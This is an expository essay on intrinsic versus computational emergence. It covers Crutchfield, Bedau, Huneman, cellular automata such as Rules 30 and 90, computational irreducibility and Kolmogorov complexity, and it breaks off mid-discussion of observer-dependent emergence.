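# Intrinsic and computational emergence: whether they can be told apart, and what follows for predicting intelligent behaviour

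## What do "intrinsic" and "computational" emergence mean?

Emergence is the appearance, in a system of many interacting parts, of organised behaviour that is not specified in the rules for the parts. George Henry Lewes gave the term its philosophical sense in 1875, and physicists, biologists and computer scientists have since adopted it for their own purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, these uses roughly share the idea that emergent things arise out of more fundamental things and yet are "novel" or "irreducible" with respect to them. Both words are hard to define precisely, because a pattern can be new to one observer and familiar to another, and a computer program may quickly produce behaviour that nobody can work out on paper.

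Suppose a flock of birds turns together without a leader, and each bird follows a few rules about its nearest neighbours: stay close, avoid collisions and match their heading. None of these rules refers to the flock. The birds and their rules make up the micro level, while the flock, with its shape and direction of travel, belongs to the macro level. Describing the flock instead of the individual birds leaves out detail, because many arrangements of birds count as "a flock heading north". Merging many micro states into one macro state in this way is called coarse-graining. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) defines emergence as the existence of a coarse-grained theory that predicts accurately from much less data than the micro description contains. Gignoux, Chérel and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence and complex systems*, note that no single definition has won agreement, and restate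 the problem as whether some function or algorithm links a system's micro state to its macro state.

A complete model of the flock would contain the rules, the position and velocity of every bird at the start, and any outside inputs, such as gusts of wind or a hawk. Simulation means applying the rules to the starting state, then to the result, and so on. A shortcut is a way to find a later state with much less work than simulating every step. For example, if the flock circled a lake exactly once a minute, we would know without a simulation that it would be back where it started after an hour.

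Writers on emergence often fail to separate three questions about such a pattern: whether anyone can derive it from a complete model, whether there is a shortcut to deriving it, and whether the system itself uses it. They have used each of the words "intrinsic" and "computational" to answer more than one of these questions.

### Cellular automata and their numbers

Real birds are too complicated to reason about exactly, so much of the literature uses cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update in steps, all following one fixed rule that uses only the values of nearby cells. In the simplest family, the elementary cellular automata, the grid is a single row, every cell holds 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells with two possible values each can form eight patterns, so a rule is a table with eight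 entries, each 0 or 1, and there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

The number of a rule is simply its table in code. List the eight patterns from 111 down to 000, write the new value of the middle cell under each, and read the eight digits as a binary number. Rule 54 looks like this:

| Left, middle and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
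| Middle cell at the next step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00110110, is 32 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 54.

When rule 54 starts from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the next four rows are 111, 10001, 1110111 and 100010001, with 0s on either side. At every even step, the 1s are four cells apart, out to a distance equal to the number of steps taken. This formula is a full shortcut, because it gives the millionth row without computing the ones before it. The formula does not work for an irregular starting row. *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) shows one such run, with 200 steps on a row of 200 cells. Once a filter removes the repetitive background, several types of "particle" become visible, moving through the row and interacting. Whether a shortcut exists therefore depends on the starting state as well as on the rule.

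### New to whom?

James Crutchfield, a physicist then at Berkeley, asked what the "something new" in emergence is new relative to. He distinguished three notions of emergence. The loosest is the intuitive one, that something new appears. He pointed out that this notion alone has little or no content, because almost any system that changes over time would qualify.

His second notion is pattern formation, in which an observer identifies organisation in a system. One of his examples is deterministic chaos, in which exact equations produce behaviour that looks random because the observer can neither measure the starting state finely enough nor compute well enough to predict what follows. The equations always lead from one state to a unique next state, so the unpredictability is new only to the observer. Order can also be new only to the observer. Scientists once denied that there were patterns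 in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that oscillates, and the reaction's behaviour did not change when they accepted that there were.

Crutchfield compares such an observer to the receiver on a communication channel who already has the codebook. Any signal the codebook cannot decode is noise to that receiver. Physicists sometimes extend the codebook. When they meet a new state of matter, nobody at first knows its "order parameter", the quantity that captures how it is organised, and finding one can take considerable invention. But the codebook still belongs to the physicists, and extending it does not change how the matter behaves.

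Intrinsic emergence, the third notion, differs in that the receiver is part of the system. Crutchfield's main example is a capital market, where traders and firms use prices to decide what to produce, invest in and own, and those prices result from their collective behaviour. The prices have effects even if nobody outside the market recognises them as a pattern. In his words, "the system itself capitalizes on patterns that appear". The receiver needs enough information-processing capacity to take advantage of the pattern, but it need not hold anything like an explicit picture of the whole system. Crutchfield uses "model" in a behavioural sense, so an investigator may have to infer an agent's model from its memory and responses.

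The example assumes an idealised market in which prices fully reflect all available information, but intrinsic emergence requires only that traders act on the price. Flocking birds are a harder case. Crutchfield lists them among the phenomena that pattern formation cannot adequately describe, yet a bird that merely matches its neighbours is responding to micro facts and may not use the flock's overall shape at all. Settling the case requires a way to detect whether the birds use that shape. Crutchfield starts from the epsilon-machine, a minimal predictive model that an investigator reconstructs from a system's behaviour.

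Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, took the opposite view and placed all emergence on the observer's side. They imagine an observer as a set of detectors, devices that each give a yes-or-no response, together with tools for describing what the detectors pick up. The relative complexity of a system is then the difficulty of describing it with that equipment. Normally, when one more detector becomes active, the description gets longer. Emergence occurs when it gets shorter:

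$$C_{t+\Delta t}(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_k) < C_t(S \mid T, D_1, \dots, D_{k-1})$$

Here S is the system, T the descriptive tools and D₁ to D_k the detectors, and D_k has just become active. For example, a listener who recognises a word can forget the individual speech sounds that made it up, which makes the description shorter. Bonabeau and Dessalles conclude from this that "emergence does not lie in the system itself" and that nothing would emerge without human observers.

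The definition is useful but does not support so strong a conclusion. They have shown that emergence needs a detector, and they explicitly count computational devices as observers. By their own description, a trader who sells when the price passes a threshold is a detector, and that trader is inside the market. Their account therefore rules out emergence without any observer, but not Crutchfield's case, where the observer is part of the system.

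Other classifications make much the same distinction. Gignoux and colleagues report a 2006 classification by de Haan that separates "discovery", where an observer finds something that has no consequences for the system, from "mechanistic" emergence, where the consequences are real and independent of the observer. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) proposes a similar restriction for language models, using the word "emergence" only when new coarse-grained representations inside the network are responsible for successful performance. A sudden rise in a test score would not be enough on that view.

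### Emergence by computation

Philosophers of simulation instead asked what it takes to get a macro behaviour out of a complete model. In the broad sense, behaviour is computationally emergent if it follows from such a model and can be obtained by running it. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, named the narrower case in which the behaviour can be derived only by running the model. Many authors mean only this narrower case when they write "computational emergence". According to *Setting the demons loose*, the narrower notion is attractive because it keeps the ordinary scientific picture of the world while attributing the unpredictability of emergent things to more than human ignorance.

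Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, defends the narrow version by criticising its main rival, which looks for properties of wholes that are not mere sums over the parts. He argues that this test is too weak because nearly everything except mass passes it. He prefers to call processes emergent. In his example, a row of cells starts as 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every cell flips at each step. The resulting blinking pattern belongs to no single cell, but the process is not emergent, because one can work out the row at step n just by checking whether n is odd or even. The same pattern could also be the end state of a simulation of people imitating one another. If only the simulation could reveal that outcome, the pattern would count as emergent in that case, so whether a pattern is emergent can depend on its history.

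An outcome can follow from a complete model and still resist compression, which can mean shortening either a description or a computation. Kolmogorov complexity concerns the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and a long record of coin tosses will almost certainly have no program much shorter than itself. Compressing a computation means reaching a later state with far fewer operations than the simulation needs. Huneman observes that a short program can produce a sequence of states to which there is no shortcut. Conversely, a stored list of a million coin tosses has no short description, but looking up toss number 500,000 is trivial.

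The Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway, is the standard example of a system whose rules are short but whose results take a lot of computation to work out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains what this means for a bounded observer, one with limited data, memory or computing time. An observer with enough computation can simulate the game exactly by iterating the rule, a method with a short description. An observer without enough computation has to learn about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and about what happens when they collide. This knowledge lets it predict the game approximately with less computation. Oddly, the weaker observer may therefore have to learn more about the macro level than the stronger one.

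Whether an exact shortcut exists is a question for complexity theory, which measures how the work of solving a family of problems grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input length. NC contains the problems that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that length. For an input of a million symbols, the base-two logarithm is about 20, so predicting an automaton at that speed would be a shortcut. The P-complete problems are the hardest in P. Every problem in P can be translated into each of them with little computation, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for all of P, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. The PSPACE-complete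 problems are at least as hard as these, and are the hardest of those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every one of them correctly. Open-ended questions, such as whether a certain pattern will ever appear in a run, can be undecidable. The state of a finite automaton after a stated number of steps can always be computed, given enough time, by running the automaton.

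Huneman uses these classes to argue that the lack of a shortcut is a fact about the system rather than about our abilities. He relies on a 1992 theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a set of automata that all receive the same input, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule sets that input by counting how many automata are in each state. If the rule refers to no particular state (for instance, "send 0 if all states are equally common"), a polynomial-time algorithm can predict the system. If the rule does single out states, prediction is PSPACE-complete. The theorem draws an objective line between families of problems, but it judges them by their worst cases, so an individual run on the hard side may still be easy, as the single-cell start of rule 54 was. Huneman also assumes, as complexity theorists commonly do, that P and PSPACE are different. Without that assumption, the theorem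 doesn't rule out a polynomial method for the hard side.

### The second meaning of "intrinsic"

Emergence is usually divided today into weak and strong, as in *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), rather than into intrinsic and computational. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) adds a third, "nominal" kind. People who contrast intrinsic with computational emergence generally use "intrinsic" to mean novelty that no model, however complete, could derive or compress. This irreducible sense differs from Crutchfield's functional sense, in which the system itself uses what emerges. Emergence can be computational and also intrinsic in the functional sense, as when a programmer runs a market of simulated traders and they respond to a price that their own trading produced.

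Some researchers defend the irreducible sense under other names. Peter Cariani, who works on neural coding and cybernetics, contrasts combinatoric emergence with creative emergence. In *L’émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux* (1997), he compares combinatoric emergence to forming new strings from existing letters, and creative emergence to making new kinds of letters. To tell them apart, an observer models the system and tries to keep predicting it. The observer's existing variables suffice if the system only recombines its elements, but if it has created a new element, the observer must add a new observable to regain predictability, which gives the model another dimension.

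Cariani (2009) argues in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* that pure computation can generate new combinations of its symbols but no new basic symbols, unless it has states or processes hidden from the observer. To go further, it must connect to something outside its symbol set, whether people, the world through sensors and effectors, or analog dynamics of its own. Examples among artefacts are scarce. In *Self-organization and novelty*, Soler-Adillon and Penny find only one in Cariani's writings, the electrochemical devices of the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask. They compare this sort of emergence to an animal species acquiring a new sense organ.

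Cariani's test does not establish irreducible novelty. It compares a system with an observer's existing model, and Cariani says openly that novelty is relative to such a model. An observer who has to add a variable learns that the old model was incomplete. The test cannot settle whether a complete model, including all of the device's chemistry and surroundings, would also have failed.

In *Emergence in Dynamical Systems*, the philosopher John Collier (2013) sets aside computational emergence because it reduces to combinations of program steps. He argues for the bolder idea that philosophers now call strong emergence, in which macro properties have causal powers that the micro facts do not explain even in principle. He grants that the lack of a general formula for a system's behaviour is weak evidence of strong emergence. No such formula gives the paths of three bodies under gravity, but a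 large enough computer could calculate them for any finite time and to any chosen accuracy, which he calls stepwise computability. His candidates for strong emergence are systems that lose energy over time.

One example is the planet Mercury, which rotates three times for every two orbits of the Sun. Tidal friction locked it into that ratio but could have produced others. Collier puts the chance of a one-to-one lock at about a half, the actual ratio at about a third, and higher ratios at the remainder. The boundaries between the starting conditions that lead to each outcome are almost certainly fractal, so tiny differences determine the result, and he concludes that the outcome was unpredictable even in principle. That seems right for an astronomer who works from measurements, but a complete model contains the exact starting state. Unless Mercury began exactly on a boundary, it is hard to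 see why a sufficiently fine calculation would not find the ratio.

His other main case is a fluid in a closed container, heated gently from below, which changes rather suddenly from conducting heat to carrying it in regular convection cells, called Bénard cells. Collier holds that nobody can compute the convecting state from the molecules' equations of motion, and that physicists can calculate the point of transition only because they already know that convection occurs. He also concedes that "interesting computational models can be made". If one of those models starts with molecules and ends with convection cells, the cells are computationally emergent, even if nobody can derive them from the equations on paper. In both cases, Collier mainly establishes that prediction is difficult, which is not enough for his argument.

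The table sets the three questions side by side. "None known" means no exact shortcut that works for starting states in general.

| Example | Derivable from a complete model? | Shortcut? | Used by the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huneman's blinking row of cells | Yes | Yes | No |
| The price in a textbook market, calculable from supply and demand | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the traders |
| The Game of Life from an arbitrary start | Yes | None known | No |
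| A working computer made of gliders in the Game of Life | Yes | None known | Yes, gliders carry its signals |
| Mercury's spin ratio, on Collier's reading | No (disputed) | No | No |
| A new sensor in a device like Pask's, if a complete model would also miss it | No (disputed) | No | Yes, by the device |

Two of the eight possible combinations are missing because a shortcut is a way of deriving the result, so an underivable result can't have one. The glider computer is a slightly awkward entry because its gliders have a function in the machine, but a person arranged them to perform it, whereas Crutchfield's traders arrive at a price that nobody planned.

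## What does it take to derive an emergent pattern from its rules?

An emergent phenomenon depends on its parts, as a flock depends on its birds, yet it is also supposed to be autonomous from them. Bedau calls these the two hallmarks of emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. They seem to conflict, and he reconciles them by asking how someone with a complete model could derive the behaviour of the whole.

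### Bedau's argument

Bedau begins with the broadest notion, nominal emergence. A property is nominally emergent if a whole has it but the parts cannot have properties of that kind. For example, a cup of water is fluid, but a single molecule cannot be. Both hallmarks hold, because the cup depends on its molecules and fluidity does not apply to them. But nearly every property of a large thing qualifies. Being a circle is nominally emergent because no point on a circle has a shape, yet anyone who knows that the points all lie equally far from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle. Philosophers traditionally call such properties "resultant" and contrast them with emergent ones.

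Collier defends strong emergence, the most demanding notion. Bedau accepts that the causal powers it requires are possible but sees no evidence that science needs them.

Weak emergence, in which the behaviour can be derived only by simulation, falls between the two. It applies to nominally emergent properties of systems in which the local rules and the states of the parts determine everything. Simulation in Bedau's sense need not happen on a computer. A traffic jam on a real road forms in the same way, car by car.

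He illustrates the definition with two-dimensional cellular automata in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. In the one he calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell therefore grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps. We can work out without running the automaton that 2,001 × 2,001 cells will be alive after 1,000 steps, so the size of the square is merely resultant.

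In the Game of Life, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Bedau's example is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern that expands, scattering debris and gliders, and stops growing after 1,103 steps. The only known way to find this out is to run the game, and Bedau counts the end of the pattern's growth as weakly emergent.

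Bedau argues that the causal power of a weakly emergent thing is just the combined power of its parts. His example is a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that sends out a new glider every 46 steps. One cell in the gliders' path comes alive when a glider reaches it, stays alive for three more steps and is then dead for 42. The gun can be said to cause this rhythm, but only through its cells, which all follow the update rule, so it can't break the micro rules or compete with them. For the same reason, Bedau has no difficulty with "downward causation", in which a whole affects its parts. The gun at one moment affects individual cells at later moments, so nothing has to cause itself.

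The autonomy that remains is explanatory. If a disorderly pattern happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, the histories of its individual cells explain that stream completely. If a gun emits the same six gliders, the histories of its cells leave out the fact that any other gun of the same kind would have produced the same stream, whatever cells it was made of. In Bedau's everyday example, a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office is late. Tracing each car that got in the way would explain this, but it would miss the fact that everyone would still have been late with other cars on the road. Bedau calls this sturdier kind of autonomy "ontological" because it reveals a real structure at the macro level, but he posits no new causes.

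### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Two elementary cellular automata show how much a small difference between rules can matter. Black cells represent 1s and white cells represent 0s.

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Its own colour makes no difference. From a single black cell, the next four rows are 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001. Each black cell in effect sends a copy of itself to the left and to the right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel out. The colour of a cell therefore depends only on whether an odd or even number of routes lead to it from the starting cell. A route of t steps that ends at position i must include (t + i)/2 steps to the right, and the number of ways to arrange those steps is a binomial coefficient. So the colour is

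$$x_t(i) = \binom{t}{(t+i)/2} \bmod 2$$

whenever t + i is even and i lies between −t and t. All other cells are white.

Lucas' theorem gives a quick way to tell whether one of these enormous coefficients is odd without calculating it. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) applies the theorem to several automata. The coefficient C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k matches a 1 in the same place in t. In binary, 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten 0s, so only k = 0 and k = 1,024 pass, and row 1,024 has exactly two black cells, one at each end. Row 1,023 has 1,024 black cells, because 1,023 is ten 1s in binary and every k from 0 to 1,023 passes. Finding the colour of a cell in row 1,000,000 only requires comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, whereas simulating all the rows up to that point takes about a trillion cell updates.

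Rule 90's formula for a single starting cell extends to all starting rows, whereas Rule 54's fails for irregular ones. If the starting row has several black cells, we can work out the pattern from each one separately and then overlay the patterns, with black on black giving white.

Rule 30 is only slightly different. If p, q and r are the values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, the new value is

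$$p + q + r + qr \bmod 2$$

Without the product qr, Rule 30 would be Rule 150, which has the same kind of shortcut as Rule 90. Because of that product, patterns from separate cells don't simply overlap. From one black cell, Rule 30 produces regular stripes on the left and apparent disorder elsewhere. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and has seemed random as far as anyone has followed it.

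The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has studied this column since the 1980s. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about it:

1. Does the column never become periodic?
2. Are black and white equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n operations?

The first billion cells never settle into a repeating cycle, and 500,025,038 of them are black, but that proves nothing about later cells. The third question is whether a shortcut exists. Wolfram has looked for one with statistical tests and neural networks and found none.

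All three problems were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an independent project on them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) sorts the results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by early October, and none of the 40 groups in theoretical computer science is about Rule 30.

Erica Jen made partial progress in 1986 by proving that two columns of the pattern can't both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever becomes constant if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. He used Claude Opus 5 for drafting and scripts but derived the proofs himself. Rule 90 differs here too, because if it starts with black cells only at positions −1 and 1, the two sides always cancel and the centre column stays white forever.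 Condrey's theorem rules out only repeating cycles of length one, and even length two remains open.

Nersissian's results show why a partial shortcut may not help. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge of the Rule 30 pattern repeats, and each has a formula. For the eighth diagonal, the colour at step n is

$$\binom{n+10}{14} + \binom{n+1}{9} + \binom{n}{16} \bmod 2$$

This is as good a shortcut as Rule 90's. But each new cell of the centre column lies one diagonal deeper than the last, so each needs a new formula. Nersissian points out that even a short formula may take a lot of work to find.

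### What counts as a shortcut?

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no way to significantly reduce the work of finding out what it will do. Bedau treats computational irreducibility as another name for weak emergence.

The word "significantly" is vague. Running Rule 30 for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram does not doubt that someone could exploit regularities in the pattern to get below n², but he still suspects that the rule is irreducible. In his third prize question, he sets the threshold at n, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

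In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) finds another fault in the informal idea that one can reach step n only by going through all the earlier steps. A program could go through slightly different steps instead. For example, Rule 135 is Rule 30 with the colours swapped. Someone could run Rule 135 from a single white cell on a black background, then swap the colours of the last row. This would give a row of Rule 30 without producing any of its earlier rows, but it would not be a shortcut.

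Zwirn therefore defines irreducibility for programs on a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. Let f(n) be the system's state at step n. The definition has three parts:

- An enumerating program for f writes out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the running time of the fastest one.
- An approximation of such a program writes out other results, r₁ to rₙ. A second program must be able to turn each rᵢ into f(i) in a time that grows no faster than T(i)/i, which is roughly the average cost of one step.
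- The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) does it by first running an approximation up to rₙ and then converting rₙ into f(n).

In the example with swapped colours, rᵢ is the negative of row i. Writing out n rows takes about n² operations, which leaves about n operations for the conversion, enough to swap the colours of one row. Using Rule 135 therefore counts as going through the steps, as it should.

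Zwirn also proves that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than the fastest enumerating program. Rule 90 is therefore reducible, since Lucas' test gives all of row 1,000,000 with about 20 million digit comparisons. Zwirn suspects that Rule 110, which can run any program, is irreducible, and he lists several other candidates. But he reports that a proof is out of reach for all of them. Nobody had proved that any function is irreducible in his sense.

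### Might someone still find a shortcut?

If we know of no case for certain, weak emergence may only reflect how little we have discovered so far. Bedau replies that his definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone found a short way to derive when the R pentomino stops growing, we would learn that its stopping time had never been weakly emergent. A faster computer would not change whether a pattern is weakly emergent, because even an instant simulation would go through every step.

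That makes weak emergence objective, but it leaves Bedau unsure which things have it. He says our only option is to watch the R pentomino, but he offers no proof. Past failures to find a shortcut are not very strong evidence that none exists. Fortnow's list includes a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps, which many computer scientists had believed to be the limit.

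Huneman looks for a firmer basis in a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about automata that share an input and a table for changing state. Prediction takes polynomial time if the global rule is constant-free, meaning that it names no particular state, and is PSPACE-complete otherwise.

A small case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are three red automata, two green ones and one blue one. On input 1, red turns green, green turns blue and blue turns red. The global rule sends 0 if the three colours are equally common and 1 if they are not. The first input is 1, and afterwards there are three green automata, two blue ones and one red one. The group sizes are still three, two and one, and the rule depends only on those sizes, so it sends 1 at every step. The population returns to its starting state every three steps, so its state at step 1,000,000 is the same as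 at step 1.

This reasoning works for every constant-free rule. The input can change only after two groups have merged by moving into the same state, and merged groups never separate, because they receive the same inputs from then on. With m states there can be at most m − 1 mergers. While the input stays the same, the next merger comes within m steps or not at all. Simulating about m² steps is therefore enough. After that the population only repeats itself, so arithmetic gives its state at any later time.

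If the rule sends 0 whenever more than two automata are red, the input depends on which colour the group of three has reached, and it can change repeatedly without any merger. Three colours are still easy to handle, but the work can grow explosively with the number of states. Huneman quotes the three authors' conclusion that for PSPACE-complete cases there "seems to be no better prediction method other than simulation".

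The line between the two families of rules would exist even for a being with unlimited cognitive abilities, as he says, but calling one family hard still assumes that P and PSPACE differ. He adds that PSPACE would be strictly larger than NP (the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time) even if P equalled NP, but nobody has proved that either.

A proof that P differs from NP would give him what he needs, because PSPACE contains NP. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, about computations that use only addition and multiplication. This result does not separate P from PSPACE. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, calls it the most important result in the field that year. According to the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026),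 P versus NP was still open in December, and AI was unlikely to settle it soon.

For the Game of Life, we don't need the assumption. Conway proved that gliders and other patterns can form a computer that runs any program. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems take exponentially many steps to solve, whatever program we use. If a formula as fast as Rule 90's worked for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, we could use it to solve those problems quickly, so no such formula exists.

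This is a better argument for objectivity than Huneman's, but both rely on worst cases, so there might still be a shortcut for the R pentomino.

### Random outcomes and long derivations

Rule 30 also presents the opposite difficulty. If it has no shortcut, its centre column is a clear example of weak emergence, yet it looks like a series of coin tosses, and most people would expect something emergent to be organised. Huneman himself raises this objection. Some automata can run any program, so one of them will eventually reach a state that encodes a random number, and that state would count as emergent. So would contrived properties such as "being in state X, Y or Z", where X, Y and Z are all random.

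Huneman replies that emergence belongs primarily to processes, and to properties only as outcomes of those processes. This excludes the contrived properties, because no single process has "X, Y or Z" as its outcome. To deal with random outcomes, he uses the filters that Crutchfield and Hanson developed, of the kind that revealed the particles in rule 54. In some automata, the filters reveal a catalogue of particles and collisions. Rule 22, started from a random row, has no regular background to remove and still looks chaotic after filtering. Huneman can therefore divide incompressible processes into random ones and "interesting" ones.

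The division matches the ordinary use of the word, but the filter is what separates the two groups, so incompressibility alone is not enough for emergence in the usual sense. The two requirements are also in tension, because the more structure a filter finds, the more reason there is to expect at least a partial shortcut. For example, if a particle moves in a straight line until it hits another, an observer can skip the steps in between.

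A last objection is that simulation is also a derivation. If running the rules produces the pattern, the pattern follows from the rules and nothing about it is irreducible. Collier set computational emergence aside for roughly this reason. Symons (2008) holds in *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* that computational models can explain particular cases of emergence but do not help answer the general metaphysical questions about it.

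Bedau concedes most of this. He describes a simulation as a special, long-winded kind of derivation, and he expects that his version of emergence won't satisfy anyone who wants emergence to account for irreducible phenomena. He does claim that weak emergence has explanatory autonomy. That autonomy may amount to little, since his accidental stream of gliders is autonomous only in that we have to run the game to discover it.

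The glider gun has a sturdier and more interesting autonomy, but this doesn't come from the lack of a shortcut. Spreading Life has no weakly emergent behaviour, according to Bedau, yet it obeys a macro law just as sturdy as the gun's. If any cell is alive at the start, wherever it is, life spreads over the whole grid. The gun also has a shortcut. After running it for 46 steps and seeing it return to its original shape with one more glider on the way, we can use simple arithmetic to work out the position of the millionth glider, provided that nothing gets in the way.

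## Can compressibility tell the two kinds apart?

People often call a pattern emergent when they can't connect it to its parts. Brodu, in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems*, points out that the reason can range from ignorance of a hidden relation to real uncomputability. Compressibility may help sort these cases. If a pattern has a short description, some rule accounts for it, although the rule may take a very long time to carry out. When there is no short description, perhaps no rule accounts for the pattern, and it is emergent in the irreducible sense.

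### Short programs for long rows

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of 0s and 1s, the length in bits of its shortest program, is

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p. Programs are self-delimiting, so the computer can tell where one ends without a separate marker. Switching to a different universal computer or programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two.

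A very short program can print a million 0s, but few strings can be compressed that much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs with fewer than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

Now take a closed system, with no outside inputs, whose rule is deterministic and computable. One program for its state after t steps, xₜ, consists of four pieces placed end to end: the shortest program for the rule, the shortest program for the starting state, the shortest program for the number t, and a fixed routine that applies the rule to the start t times. The shortest program for xₜ can't be longer than this one, so

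$$K(x_t) \le K(\text{rule}) + K(\text{start}) + K(t) + c$$

where c is the length of the routine.

Rule 30, started from a single black cell, shows how tight this limit is. Its row after a million steps is 2,000,001 cells wide. Specifying the rule takes eight bits, and the starting row takes hardly more. Writing one million in binary takes 20 bits, and marking where the number ends takes about a dozen more. The rest of the program belongs to the constant, which is the same for every row. A program of about the same length could even print the whole history up to that row, roughly a trillion cells, by printing each row as it computes it. Rule 30's output therefore has a short description, even though the time needed to compute it resists compression.

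The same result holds for Rule 90. Under both rules the outermost cells of the pattern are always black, so t can be computed from the width of a row, and the shortest program for the row can't be much shorter than the shortest program for t. The complexity of the row therefore equals K(t) under both rules, give or take a constant. So Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish Rule 90, which has a shortcut, from Rule 30, which has no known one.

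Any further bits must come from the initial state or from outside the system. A row that starts with 200 random cells can contribute about 200 bits to its later states. A physical system may contribute far more, because a position or a speed is a real number, whose digits may go on forever without a pattern. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, Bédard and Bergeron (2022) derive the same bound for a classical mechanical system measured at regular intervals. How many digits of the initial state matter depends on how chaotic the system is.

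Suppose errors double between readings. Getting ten correct binary digits at the thousandth reading then requires 1,010 digits of the starting state, because each step makes the reading depend on one more digit. The record's complexity can keep growing forever, at one bit per reading, but all of that information was in the starting state. A thousand readings of ten digits make 10,000 bits, so the starting digits and the rule for calculating the record are still much shorter than a copy of it. If errors grew more than about a thousandfold between readings, a copy would be at least as short, even though the system would still be deterministic.

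### Why nobody can certify novelty

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. Suppose one could, and it were 10,000 bits long. We could build it into a larger program that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates K for each and prints the first with a complexity above 1,000,000. The larger program would need only a little more than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. A longer program for K would lead to the same contradiction, because we can raise the threshold, and raising it from a million to a billion adds only about ten bits to the larger program.

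The mathematician Gregory Chaitin extended the argument from calculation to proof. His version replaces the calculation of K with a search through all the proofs in a formal system for one that shows K(x) > L for some string x. If L is larger than the search program, finding such a proof would lead to the same contradiction. So every consistent formal system has a limit above which it can't prove the complexity of any particular string lies, although nearly all long strings are that complex. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

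We can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. This length eventually reaches K(x), but we have no general way to know when it has.

This makes any compression test for irreducible emergence one-sided. Producing a short program shows that a pattern is reducible, but nobody can show that a long pattern is irreducible, however many compressors have failed on it. Suppose an unfamiliar device outputs a million bits that none of our compressors can shorten. If we knew that the device tossed coins, the counting argument would make us almost certain that no short program for the bits exists. But they could also be the first million cells of Rule 30's centre column, which a very short program can generate. We would find that program only if we thought of trying Rule 30.

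Even a certificate would not settle the matter, because it would concern the wrong quantity. A record of coin tosses is incompressible taken alone. Irreducible emergence depends on what remains unexplained once we have the complete model. That calls for the conditional complexity K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as an extra input. For any deterministic, computable system,

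$$K(x_t \mid \text{complete model}) \le K(t) + c$$

An exception would need either a law of nature that no program can compute or events that happen by chance. Chance events would produce many incompressible bits, but so do coin tosses, so by this test a coin would be as good a source of emergent novelty as a brain.

### Emergence relative to what an observer knows

Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, build their account on conditional complexity. Their observer is itself a computing system that holds a formal theory. An observation is an interaction in which observer and system disturb each other, and it leaves the observer with a string that captures the system's recent states to within a fixed error. The system's behaviour up to some later time shows observer-dependent emergence if, in simplified notation,

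$$K(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{theory, observation, computation so far}) > c_I + c_O + c_e$$

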